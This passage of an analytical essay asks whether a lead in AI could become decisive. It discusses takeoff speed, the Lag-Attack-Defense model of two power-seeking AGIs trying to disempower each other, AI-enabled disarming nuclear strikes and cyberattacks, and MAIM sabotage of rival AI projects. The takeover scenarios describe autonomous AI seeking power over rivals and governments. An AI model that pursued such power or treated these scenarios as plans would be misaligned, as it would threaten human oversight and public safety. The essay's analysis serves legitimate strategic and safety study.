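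The change in opinion is weak evidence that the older view was wrong. As Millidge points out, the singleton view also predicts a close race. If the winner will gain everything, many groups should try to win, and they may be nearly level until one group's AI begins to improve itself faster. Both views therefore predict a crowded field in 2026. They differ on whether the leader's advantage will grow rapidly or stay small enough for others to catch up once AI systems do most of the work of AI research.

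## How a lead in AI could become decisive

When the best AI projects are only months apart, a lead is decisive only if the leader can use it before anyone catches up. That depends on how fast the leading system improves and how fast its rivals follow. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers these questions in successive chapters, one on the speed of takeoff and one on the gap between projects.

### The speed of improvement

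Bostrom writes the speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When recalcitrance is high, a lot of effort brings only a small gain. Progress speeds up if optimization power grows or recalcitrance falls.

At first the effort comes from the project's researchers and from people elsewhere whose discoveries it can use. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's summary of this chapter, describes a "crossover" point after which much of the effort comes from the AI and an intelligence explosion can begin. Bostrom also expects recalcitrance to fall. He concludes that takeoff will probably be fast (minutes to days) or medium (months to years), though he does not rule out a slow one lasting decades.

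Grace wrote that she did not think the argument held. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* questioned part of the case for low recalcitrance, the idea that a new AI might find an "overhang", a stock of unused computers or written knowledge that it could exploit at once. The reader thought that developers had probably used up these stocks, and pointed out that each can give only one boost. Steady growth in computing power helps all software, so it is no reason to expect anything special from AI. The case for a fast takeoff therefore depends almost entirely on a huge increase in optimization power.

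To apply this single-system formula to a lead, suppose a follower develops exactly as the leader does but starts a fixed time L later. How the leader's advantage changes then depends on how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. In this table, I is a system's intelligence, t is time and C is a constant.

| Feedback | Growth equation | Solution | Leader's intelligence divided by follower's |
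|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | dI/dt = √I | I = t²/4 | Falls towards 1 |
| Proportional | dI/dt = I | I = eᵗ | Stays at eᴸ |
| Strong | dI/dt = I² | I = 1/(C − t) | Grows without limit as t approaches C |

With weak feedback, the follower soon almost catches up in relative terms. With proportional feedback, the leader stays ahead by the same factor indefinitely, though that factor could be enormous if growth were fast enough. A fixed lead becomes an ever larger relative advantage only if the feedback is stronger than proportional. These cases are idealized, and a real follower could also learn from the leader, which would narrow the gap in all of them.

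### Takeoff and the usual gap between projects

Bostrom then compares the length of takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. He looked at past technology races, including those for nuclear weapons and space flight, and Katja Grace summarizes the leader's advantage in them as typically a few months to a few years. For instance, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after Sputnik.

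A takeoff of a few days would be much shorter than gaps like these, so the leader would have a superintelligence before the runner-up began its takeoff. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. A medium takeoff could lead to either outcome. Bostrom adds that the leader might gain a decisive advantage even if a second project began its takeoff before the leader had finished. If progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just behind may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, as in the table's last row.

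The historical gaps are a rough guide at best. They come mostly from government programmes that were secret and very expensive, whereas AI researchers often change employers and have published many of their methods. Bostrom thinks a rival that closely monitored the leader might still need months to switch to the leader's approach. One reader in Grace's group doubted this, arguing that a government with good enough surveillance could copy the code and run it. Another replied that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing.

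### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Comparing takeoff with the lead leaves out the time it takes to turn an advanced AI into power over others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, added this in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft they wrote for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. They imagine two AGIs that seek power. The first tries to disable the second before it can interfere, and the second tries to protect itself. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model uses four lengths of time:

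- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defence.

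"Takeoff" has a special meaning here, since an AGI could complete it before becoming superintelligent. An attack always fails if the target has a defence in place; otherwise, it permanently disempowers the target.

If the first AGI starts its takeoff at time t₀, its attack can come no earlier than t₀ + TT + AT. The second AGI starts later by LT, so its defence can be ready no earlier than t₀ + LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if the attack comes before the defence:

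t₀ + TT + AT < t₀ + LT + TT + DT

Both sides contain t₀ and TT, so these cancel:

AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time has dropped out. A long takeoff delays the leader's attack, but it delays the follower's defence by exactly as much.

This changes the early argument, because in this model the length of takeoff doesn't matter. The lead has to be longer than the extra time needed to prepare an attack rather than a defence. Suppose takeoff lasts two years, the follower is six months behind, and an attack takes two months to prepare. The leader can attack in month 26, four months before the follower completes its takeoff, even though the two projects are in takeoff together for eighteen months and the process looks gradual and safe, with no single winner. Now suppose takeoff lasts one week, the follower is one month behind, an attack takes a year and a defence takes a month. The leader finishes before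 the follower starts, as in the early scenarios, but the follower has its defences ready about ten months before the attack.

The speed of takeoff can still matter indirectly. An AGI that comes out of takeoff with greater abilities may need less time to plan an attack or a defence. The cancellation also requires both takeoffs to last equally long. If they differ, and TT₁ and TT₂ are the leader's and follower's takeoff times, the condition becomes

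AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁).

A follower that copied the leader's methods might have a shorter takeoff and recover part of its lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention another possible difference between the two, an "alignment tax", which is the capability a system might lose because of the extra constraints needed to make it safe. If only the leader accepted these constraints, it could lose some of its head start.

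### Working through the numbers

In one example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the follower lags the leader by 51. The leader wins because 100 is less than 50 + 51 = 101. If both AGIs have fewer resources, and this lengthens attack and defence by half, the times become 150 and 75. With the lag still at 51, the follower survives because 150 is more than 75 + 51 = 126.

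The first result was very close. Rearranging the condition gives AT − DT < LT, so the leader wins only if the lag is longer than the extra time attack takes compared with defence. In the example, that extra time is 50 and the lag is 51, so slowing both attack and defence by slightly more than 2% would have saved the follower. If defence takes longer than attack, limiting resources makes no difference, because the leader wins even with no lag.

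The example also assumes that scarcity leaves the lag unchanged. That may be wrong if the scarce resource is computing power, which the follower needs to build its AGI. If the lag also grew by half, to 76.5, the leader would win again, since 150 is less than 151.5. Restricting resources would then slow everything down without changing who wins.

Nobody knows how long these times would be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to calculate a minimum probability that one AGI prevails. Ignoring exact ties, there are six ways to rank the three times by length. In four of them the leader is certain to win, because either the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time. They give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

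| Order, longest first | Probability in the example | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 0.70 | Yes |
| LT, DT, AT | 0.20 | Yes |
| DT, AT, LT | 0.01 | Yes |
| DT, LT, AT | 0.01 | Yes |
| AT, LT, DT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| AT, DT, LT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The leader is certain to win in four of the cases, whose probabilities add up to 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.92. It may also win in the last two cases if the lag and defence time together exceed the attack time, so its overall probability of winning is between 0.92 and 1.

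The figure of 0.92 follows from the assumed probabilities and is not evidence about AI. Someone who thought an attack would require factories, and so would take years, might put a probability of 0.9 on the last two rows, which would reduce the lower bound to 0.1.

A second method treats each time as a bell curve and calculates a single probability that the leader wins. If the average lag is 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, all with small uncertainties, the leader is almost certain to win. If the average lag is 15 and the average attack time is 30, with defence still at 3, the leader's chance falls to about 0.3%. So the model can give a singleton almost any probability, depending on how long an attack takes.

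Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attack to be quicker than defence, because an attacker in cyberspace needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. They add that this may reverse when defenders invest enough to find and fix most of their weaknesses. Human engineers could start that work before the AGI exists, which would shorten its defence time. The lag should shrink as more projects enter the field and fill the gaps between competitors. It could grow if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps, since the second project might have to wait a long time for its own jump.

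### What the model assumes

Besides equal takeoff times, the basic model has eight assumptions:

- There are only two AGIs.
- The leader can only attack or pursue other goals, and the follower can only defend or pursue other goals.
- Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
- Each knows whether it is ahead or behind.
- An attack succeeds if, and only if, the target has not completed its defence.
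- They interact only once.
- Neither knows what the other has chosen to do.
- They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions later in the draft. Adding more AGIs makes a single winner less likely, because the leader has to satisfy AT < LT + DT against every rival. It must also divide its resources among several attacks, which lengthens AT.

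The rule that attacks either succeed or fail completely makes the course of takeoff irrelevant. The paper acknowledges that it would matter again if the outcome depended on how capable each side was at the moment of attack. If the leader is one month ahead and capability doubles every year, the leader is only about 6% more capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 20 times as capable. An outcome that depends on relative capability is much closer to the early argument, and it seems more realistic than a defence that is useless until it becomes perfect.

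The model's assumption of a single interaction is also hard to accept, because a follower that survives one attack may face another from a stronger attacker, and a defence that worked the first time may not work again. The model also doesn't cover a conflict between AI and humanity, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think would be closer to a conventional war. An AGI that won in their model would have eliminated its AI rival, but it might still have to deal with governments and armies before it was a singleton.

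The work appears to have remained a draft. In July 2024, Simon Goldstein's profile page on the Center for AI Safety's website listed it without a journal, beside another paper by the same pair that had appeared in *AI & Society*. Any reader can check the simple algebra, so the lack of peer review matters more for the estimates of attack and defence times than for the derivation.

### How quickly capability would have to double

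Millidge's essay on AI monotheism and polytheism gives a condition for a lead to become decisive, which applies when relative capability matters. A self-improving system must double its capability in much less time than separates it from its closest competitor. Otherwise, it completes only a few rounds of improvement before the competitor begins its own.

If growth is exponential and the follower repeats the leader's path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the power L/D, where L is the lead and D is the doubling time. A six-month lead with a six-month doubling time makes the leader twice as capable as the follower. With a one-month doubling time the factor is 64, and with a one-week doubling time it is about 67 million. Yudkowsky's early work assumed doubling times of seconds to hours, so he had little reason to worry about a rival a few months behind.

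Millidge doubts that doubling will be nearly that fast. Training a new model now commonly takes three to six months. A leader that had to train a successor for every round of improvement would complete only one or two rounds in a six-month lead. To become ten times as capable in two rounds, it would have to more than triple its capability each time. New computer chips and power supplies also take months or years to arrive, no matter how capable the system ordering them is.

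He also thinks the returns on effort may be diminishing, which corresponds to the weak feedback in the first table. Developers of language models have to multiply their training resources for each further fixed reduction in the model's errors. Algorithms seem to improve by a fairly constant percentage per year, but the number of people and the amount of money behind that progress have been growing quickly. If keeping up the same rate takes more and more effort, recalcitrance is rising. He gives Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power, as a counterexample because he believes investment in the hardware industry did not grow exponentially throughout that period.

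These estimates depend on AI research continuing to work much as it does now. Millidge points out that a system might learn new skills as it runs, as people do, without anyone training a replacement. Developers can also improve the software around a model, such as its tools and memory, far faster than they can train a new model. Nobody knows how much these faster improvements could add. Millidge leans weakly against a runaway process, and the evidence doesn't seem to support more confidence than that.

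### Could a slow takeoff still produce one winner?

Many critics of the early scenario concluded that a takeoff lasting years would leave no one able to dominate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued against this. He accepted a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but tried to show that even then there was at least a 30% chance that one project could take over the world if it chose to.

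Kokotajlo argued from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later designs made those steamships obsolete in turn. He suggested comparing countries with Elo ratings, the chess rating system in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He thought Germany in 1939 would probably have had about that advantage over the entire world of 1910. He also claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier.

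If a thirty-year lead was decisive in the industrial era, a three-year lead should be decisive when progress is ten times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is a hundred times faster. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo wrote that he was no historian but felt fairly confident about the historical claim. Nobody can test it, though it is plausible for battles at sea or in the air.

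He also had to explain how a project could keep such a lead when the rest of the world together makes far more discoveries. In his simple model, each project can publish a discovery or keep it secret, and can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore always has the most discoveries to work with, even though it makes only a small share of them. He expected leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, no longer sharing what they learned and living on money from investors or governments.

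Christiano had argued the opposing case in 2014, in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group. He argued that a small group usually sells or leases a new technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. Its rivals then benefit too, and larger groups overtake it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to out-compete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

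Another member of the group objected that the team would not have to out-produce the whole world, since controlling a well-chosen part of it, such as the major armies, might be enough. The required jump also depends on the team's size. A project that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same total as Christiano's team. Christiano allowed for an exception if some resource suddenly became far more valuable than anyone had expected. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90%. AI research capacity could be such a resource, but its value would have to rise both quickly and unexpectedly.

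Kokotajlo thought that AI companies could go several years without selling their technology, since DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company. Christiano replied that a company that refused to sell would have less money for research than competitors that did. But a company can sell access to an AI system while keeping its design secret, as search engines do with their ranking methods. Several leading AI companies now make their money this way.

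A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in it, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its nearest rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival discovers 1,000 ideas a year and can match those 300 in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 3,000 secret ideas.

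He illustrated this with two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If they accelerate identically, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks greatly. The wind stands for public discoveries that speed up every project. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would therefore be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

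Kokotajlo acknowledged that this removes much of the support for his conclusion. He still believed that a thirty-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era and that leads of a few months to a few years are reasonably common, but he no longer thought a project could easily maintain such a lead while everyone else was speeding up. In the comments he went further, describing a strong automatic force against a decisive advantage whenever many projects share in the progress.

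One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on a project's lead in ideas rather than its lead in time. Kokotajlo thought this might be right. If so, the correction would matter less, because a project's stock of secret ideas can keep growing even while its lead in time shrinks. Another reader suggested that research would speed up more than spying and leaks, making secrets easier to keep relative to the pace of progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

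Christiano and Kokotajlo ended up closer to agreement than they had started. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and become able to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could gain control of it. He also thought that if a company was doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that share would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, because much more of the company's acceleration would come from its own research.

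### Released models and internal ones

The close competition among AI companies in 2026 seems to support Christiano's picture, in which ideas spread and leads remain short. But outsiders can mostly compare only released products, and companies time their releases partly for commercial and safety reasons. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while a rival finishes an equally good model in June and releases it in August. The rival would appear to be one month behind when it was actually five months behind.

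The gap between a company's internal and public models could grow as AI systems do more of the research. A company that uses its best model to build the next one benefits from it long before any customer does, and may not want competitors to use or study it. Selling access also takes up computing power that the company could use for research. Competing companies' public models might then remain similar in capability while the gap between their internal models widened.

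*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, includes a version of this. According to Inference Magazine's review, AI systems in the scenario have taken over all AI research by September 2027, and progress is 50 times faster than today. The companies have stopped releasing their best models, so most countries and even parts of the American government do not know how far AI has advanced until a whistleblower goes to the press. At 50 times today's speed, a two-month lead would equal more than eight years of research at the present pace. However, Kokotajlo's correction applies here too, because a rival also working 50 times faster could make up those eight years in two months.

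Public comparisons can also exaggerate a lead if a follower holds back a strong model for longer than the leader does, perhaps because it is short of computers to serve customers or wants to test the model further. They are most likely to hide a lead when the leader has more to gain from using its model privately than from selling it, which is also when the lead would be most dangerous.

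## Hard power: weapons, cyberattack and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to taking over the world by force. An AI leader might have better drones, spies and commanders than anyone else and still not dare to attack a country that could destroy its cities in return. As long as one such country stayed outside its control, the leader would not be a singleton.

Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that who builds AGI first matters less than whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence. They argue that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, but that nuclear states will take dangerous risks to preserve deterrence if AGI threatens it. Goldstein also co-wrote the Lag-Attack-Defense model.

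### Why a disarming strike is so difficult

Nuclear states deter one another with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an enemy has struck first. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how they protect this capability by deploying their weapons in several ways. Rivals know where missile silos are, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. Mobile launchers, which Russia and China have and the United States does not, are easy to destroy but hard to find. Submarines hide in the open ocean. Many nuclear states also plan to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed.

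A counterforce strike targets these weapons instead of cities. If it succeeded completely, the attacker could use its remaining weapons to threaten the defender, which could not retaliate. Pimpale calls the ability to do this "nuclear primacy."

To escape retaliation, an attacker has to destroy almost all of the defender's nuclear weapons. For example, the defender might have 300 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. On average three launchers would survive, and the chance that none would is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the attacker also had a missile defence that stopped 90% of the warheads fired by surviving launchers, each launcher's chance of landing a warhead would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation would rise to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, which still leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that at least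 one warhead gets through.

This calculation treats failures as independent. In practice they would tend to occur together, because if a method of finding submarines missed one, it would probably miss others for the same reason. At the same average success rate, this makes a perfect strike more likely, but it also makes it more likely that many launchers survive at once, and a single submarine can carry many warheads.

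But an attacker may not need complete safety. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a decisive advantage requires bringing the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, which depends on the attacker. An AI acting for itself might not care whether cities were destroyed, but it would need the power stations and computers it ran on, at least until it could replace them.

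### The case that AI could break deterrence

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been infeasible because of its cost, not because of physical limits. He lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time and suggests how a country with a large AI lead might do them.

| Requirement | Why it has been so hard | What an AI lead might change |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | The defender can fire before the attacker's warheads arrive | Faster-arriving missiles, and cyberattacks that confuse or delay the warning |
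| Destroy submarines | The attacker must track all of them at once | Large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones |
| Destroy mobile launchers | They disperse when tension rises | The same satellites |
| Destroy silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | More accurate missiles |
| Stop surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
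| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Leaders expected fallout to kill tens of millions | Smaller, more accurate warheads that might kill tens of thousands |

The argument about interceptors uses a Cold War idea, the cost-exchange ratio. This is what one side must spend to neutralize a weapon, divided by what the other side spent on it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10, and the defender loses the arms race. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio falls to 0.1. A country could then build interceptors faster than its rival could afford to build missiles.

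Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops costs $1 million. That requires a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The prices are illustrative, and a richer country could still win at equal prices, but the forecast saving would not make the interceptor cheaper than the missile.

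The tenfold saving would itself be hard to achieve. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, administration and sales 21–22%, and the direct cost of what they sell 31–51%. If AI did all the research, administration and sales work for free and direct costs stayed the same, total costs would fall to 31–51% of today's level, a two- to threefold saving. A tenfold saving would also require cutting direct costs by two-thirds to four-fifths.

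Pimpale gives a reason to expect large savings there too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, which manufacturers spread over very few sales. He expects even larger savings in defence, where documentation and security rules add a lot of office work. However, anyone who ordered tens of thousands of interceptors would spread the design costs over many units even without AI, so some of the saving comes from volume and would be available to both sides.

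He thinks nuclear primacy could matter even if no one fired a weapon. A country that could credibly threaten to win almost any war would have enormous bargaining power. Under Nye's distinction, that is hard power even if the country never makes the threat openly.

### Doubts about speed, adaptation and testing

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. This conclusion assumes that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse those conditions, so Weisiger's conclusion does not by itself answer Pimpale's argument. The two disagree about whether AI will make weapons easy to find and intercept, and about how long a rival would take to respond.

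The time needed to build weapons supports Weisiger's position. Satellites, drones and interceptors need factories, materials and launches, and Pimpale notes that the United States will not launch the first satellite of its planned radar constellation until 2028. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, an analyst at the research organization RAND, expects many of the advantages from advanced AI to take years to appear, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. Mazarr also expects AI to improve unevenly across fields, so that no country gains an advantage in everything at once. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, construction time counts towards the attack time. If building the weapons took five years, a lead of a few months would be far too short, unless AI also shortened construction or the lead kept growing.

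The defender would also adapt during those years. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point calls the contest between concealing nuclear forces and detecting them the "hider-finder competition", and argues that AI may help the hider as much as the finder. For example, underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, and AI could insert false images into a satellite feed. Russia and Ukraine already use decoys that copy the appearance and heat of real equipment, so that the enemy wastes ammunition on them. A decoy only has to leave the attacker unsure which targets are real on the day of the strike.

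Pimpale agrees that a threatened country could add silos, submarines and mobile launchers, but expects it to lose this race if the leader's costs are much lower. His argument is stronger for a country that builds more of the same weapons than for one that finds cheaper ways to hide them.

Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines. The first ones contained no computers, and missiles can work with technology from the 1950s. Even with better sensors, physics limits how much usable sound from a submarine's engine can travel through rough seawater. They think AGI might overcome these obstacles, but they warn against assuming that an AI can do anything, however difficult.

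A frightened state also has more extreme options. It could let more officers order a launch, so that killing the president would not paralyse its forces. It could build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping that the prospect of nuclear winter would deter everyone. Missile defence would not help, because the weapons would not need to be launched. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia has reportedly kept a similar semi-automated Soviet system, and North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack on its command system would trigger an automatic launch. These measures make deterrence harder to defeat but also make accidental nuclear war more likely.

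The attacker also can't fully test its plan. It can test a sensor on its own submarines and an interceptor on its own missiles, but it can't rehearse a simultaneous attack on another country's real forces. A simulation will be wrong wherever the attacker has misunderstood those forces, and a more intelligent planner can't make up for secrets it hasn't discovered. Weisiger makes a similar point about Germany's conquest of France in 1940, a brilliant plan that would have ended in disaster if the French and British had diagnosed it sooner. He thinks an AGI might pick the best gamble available but would still be taking a risk.

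The doubts about a decisive military advantage are persuasive when one country leads another by only months and both have roughly today's technology. They are weaker if the lead lasts a decade, or if the AI can automate manufacturing as well as design. Nobody has relevant experience of either case. A decisive advantage seems possible in both, though not the natural result of having the best AI.

### Cyberattack

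Cyberattack could avoid the slow work of building weapons, since software can be copied almost instantly. Weisiger thinks it is the field where advanced AI could most plausibly outperform humans by a wide margin. AI can already find flaws in software, and Pimpale cites Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, as a demonstration. Even so, he thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to take over an early-warning system outright. He expects attacks that confuse or delay it, or make its operators trust it less.

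Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are not on any network, so no one can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. Weisiger argues that an AGI would have no reliable way past an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. Spies have carried malicious software into isolated sites on portable drives, but a disarming attack would need every such operation to work.

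Cyberattacks have been expensive for their victims, but Weisiger points out that none has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has strong reasons to use its full capabilities. This is somewhat reassuring, but the attackers were human, and a much more capable AI might do more damage.

Tests of AI cyber capability usually put an AI in a simulated network and count how often it completes an attack. A high success rate can show that the AI is able to carry out a long series of steps without help, which should worry any company or hospital with weak defences. It is much weaker evidence that the AI could defeat a state. An AI in a test can usually try again, whereas a disarming cyberattack would have to work the first time, against many different systems at nearly the same moment. The operators of those systems would disconnect machines, restore backups and switch to older equipment.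 Test designers also can't reproduce a foreign launch system whose details they don't know.

A cyberattack also risks nuclear retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) mentions that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. An attacker who blacked out a country but failed to disable its nuclear-armed submarines might be worse off than before.

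### What a leader could do if deterrence holds

Nuclear deterrence protects little beyond a state's vital interests. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Russia knew that Ukraine's fate was not worth a nuclear exchange to the United States. Goldstein and Salib expect an AGI superpower to win many more limited wars like this one, and perhaps to start more of them. If China won the AI race, for instance, the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

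Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so an AI leader could gain a great deal of territory or influence without confronting a nuclear rival. Weisiger thinks even these gains would be smaller than they look. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting. In a war between advanced armies, intense firepower destroys equipment quickly, and the speed at which factories replace it limits what a clever commander can do. He expects the gap to be widest when a modern army fights a poorly prepared one, as in the Iraq War.

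A power that won all its limited wars would dominate world politics, but its nuclear rivals could still refuse its orders at home.

### Sabotage before the leader is ready

The period before anyone has a decisive advantage may be the most dangerous. A country that expects its deterrent to stop working in three years has a reason to act now, whether or not its fears are justified. Pimpale expects states in this position to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, and target their rivals' AI and chip industries.

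*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, tried to turn this danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It argued that a country that builds superintelligence may dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and threatens everyone if it loses control, so rivals will sabotage the project before it finishes. The prospect of sabotage should then discourage countries from trying.

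The sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert interference with the training of AI systems to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to critics, say it should count as a reason to intervene when AI systems begin to design their successors without human help. They want states to discuss such thresholds in advance, warn one another before escalating, and eventually inspect one another's data centres.

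Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction. Nuclear states deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state acts first to stop a rival from gaining AI dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr thinks the difference undermines the whole idea, since the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first.

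MAIM also requires states to know how far their rivals have progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often won't. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than comparable American ones. A state might mistake a new cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project and attack it, or miss a real project until it was too late. Better spying would help, but it would also let states steal their rivals' methods, so each side would resist it.

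Even clear physical evidence may not convince officials that a rival has gained a new capability. After the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from the air, but some senior officials in Washington still did not believe the Soviets had the bomb, according to the Modern War Institute. An AI that had begun to improve itself would not leave this kind of physical evidence.

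Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND doubted that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also objected that a country might race to finish before the attack came. A project loses about as much by being forced to stop as by stopping voluntarily, so a determined government may see little reason to give up in advance.

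Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's AI projects are easy to damage. Their data centres are huge and give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. They add that sabotage would be useful even if it only slowed a determined country and made it spend money on protection. On the lack of exact thresholds, they point out that the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response, yet no one has cut off its power grid by cyberattack.

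Their case holds only if AI improves itself at a rather specific speed. Self-improvement has to be fast enough to put one country far ahead, because if progress is gradual and shared, rivals have no reason to risk war by sabotaging it. It also has to be slow enough for rivals to notice, agree on what they have seen and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the process at months to years, which would leave time, but sabotage would come too late if it took days.

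### Resilience instead of sabotage

Two of the three RAND critics, Mazarr and Karl Mueller, have also proposed ways to make an AI lead less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' fast-changing AI weapons. "Riding out" an attack is an old nuclear term for surviving it before responding. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI development takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

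Mazarr's own proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has a similar purpose. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and stay roughly level in AI. Each would also disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its power grids and other essential systems, and practise working without them. A country that can survive an AI-enabled attack and still retaliate has less reason to panic about a rival's progress.

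Hendrycks and Khoja recommend against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, while Mazarr wants both countries to protect them. Protection makes everyone calmer if no one can gain a decisive advantage, but if someone can, protecting the leader's data centres removes its rivals' last seemingly peaceful means of stopping it. Mazarr is confident because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so his advice depends on the unsettled question of how takeoff would happen.

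Preparing to survive has an advantage over sabotage because many preparations are useful even if the forecast is wrong. A stronger power grid and better computer security also protect against criminals, terrorists and accidents.

### Reassuring rivals

A leader might instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage against them. Pimpale doubts that a leading country would sign a treaty from which only its rivals gained. Patell and Guest, writing about the United States, answer that the leader would gain too, because promising not to "trample" other countries (use AI to threaten their survival) could prevent a war started out of fear.

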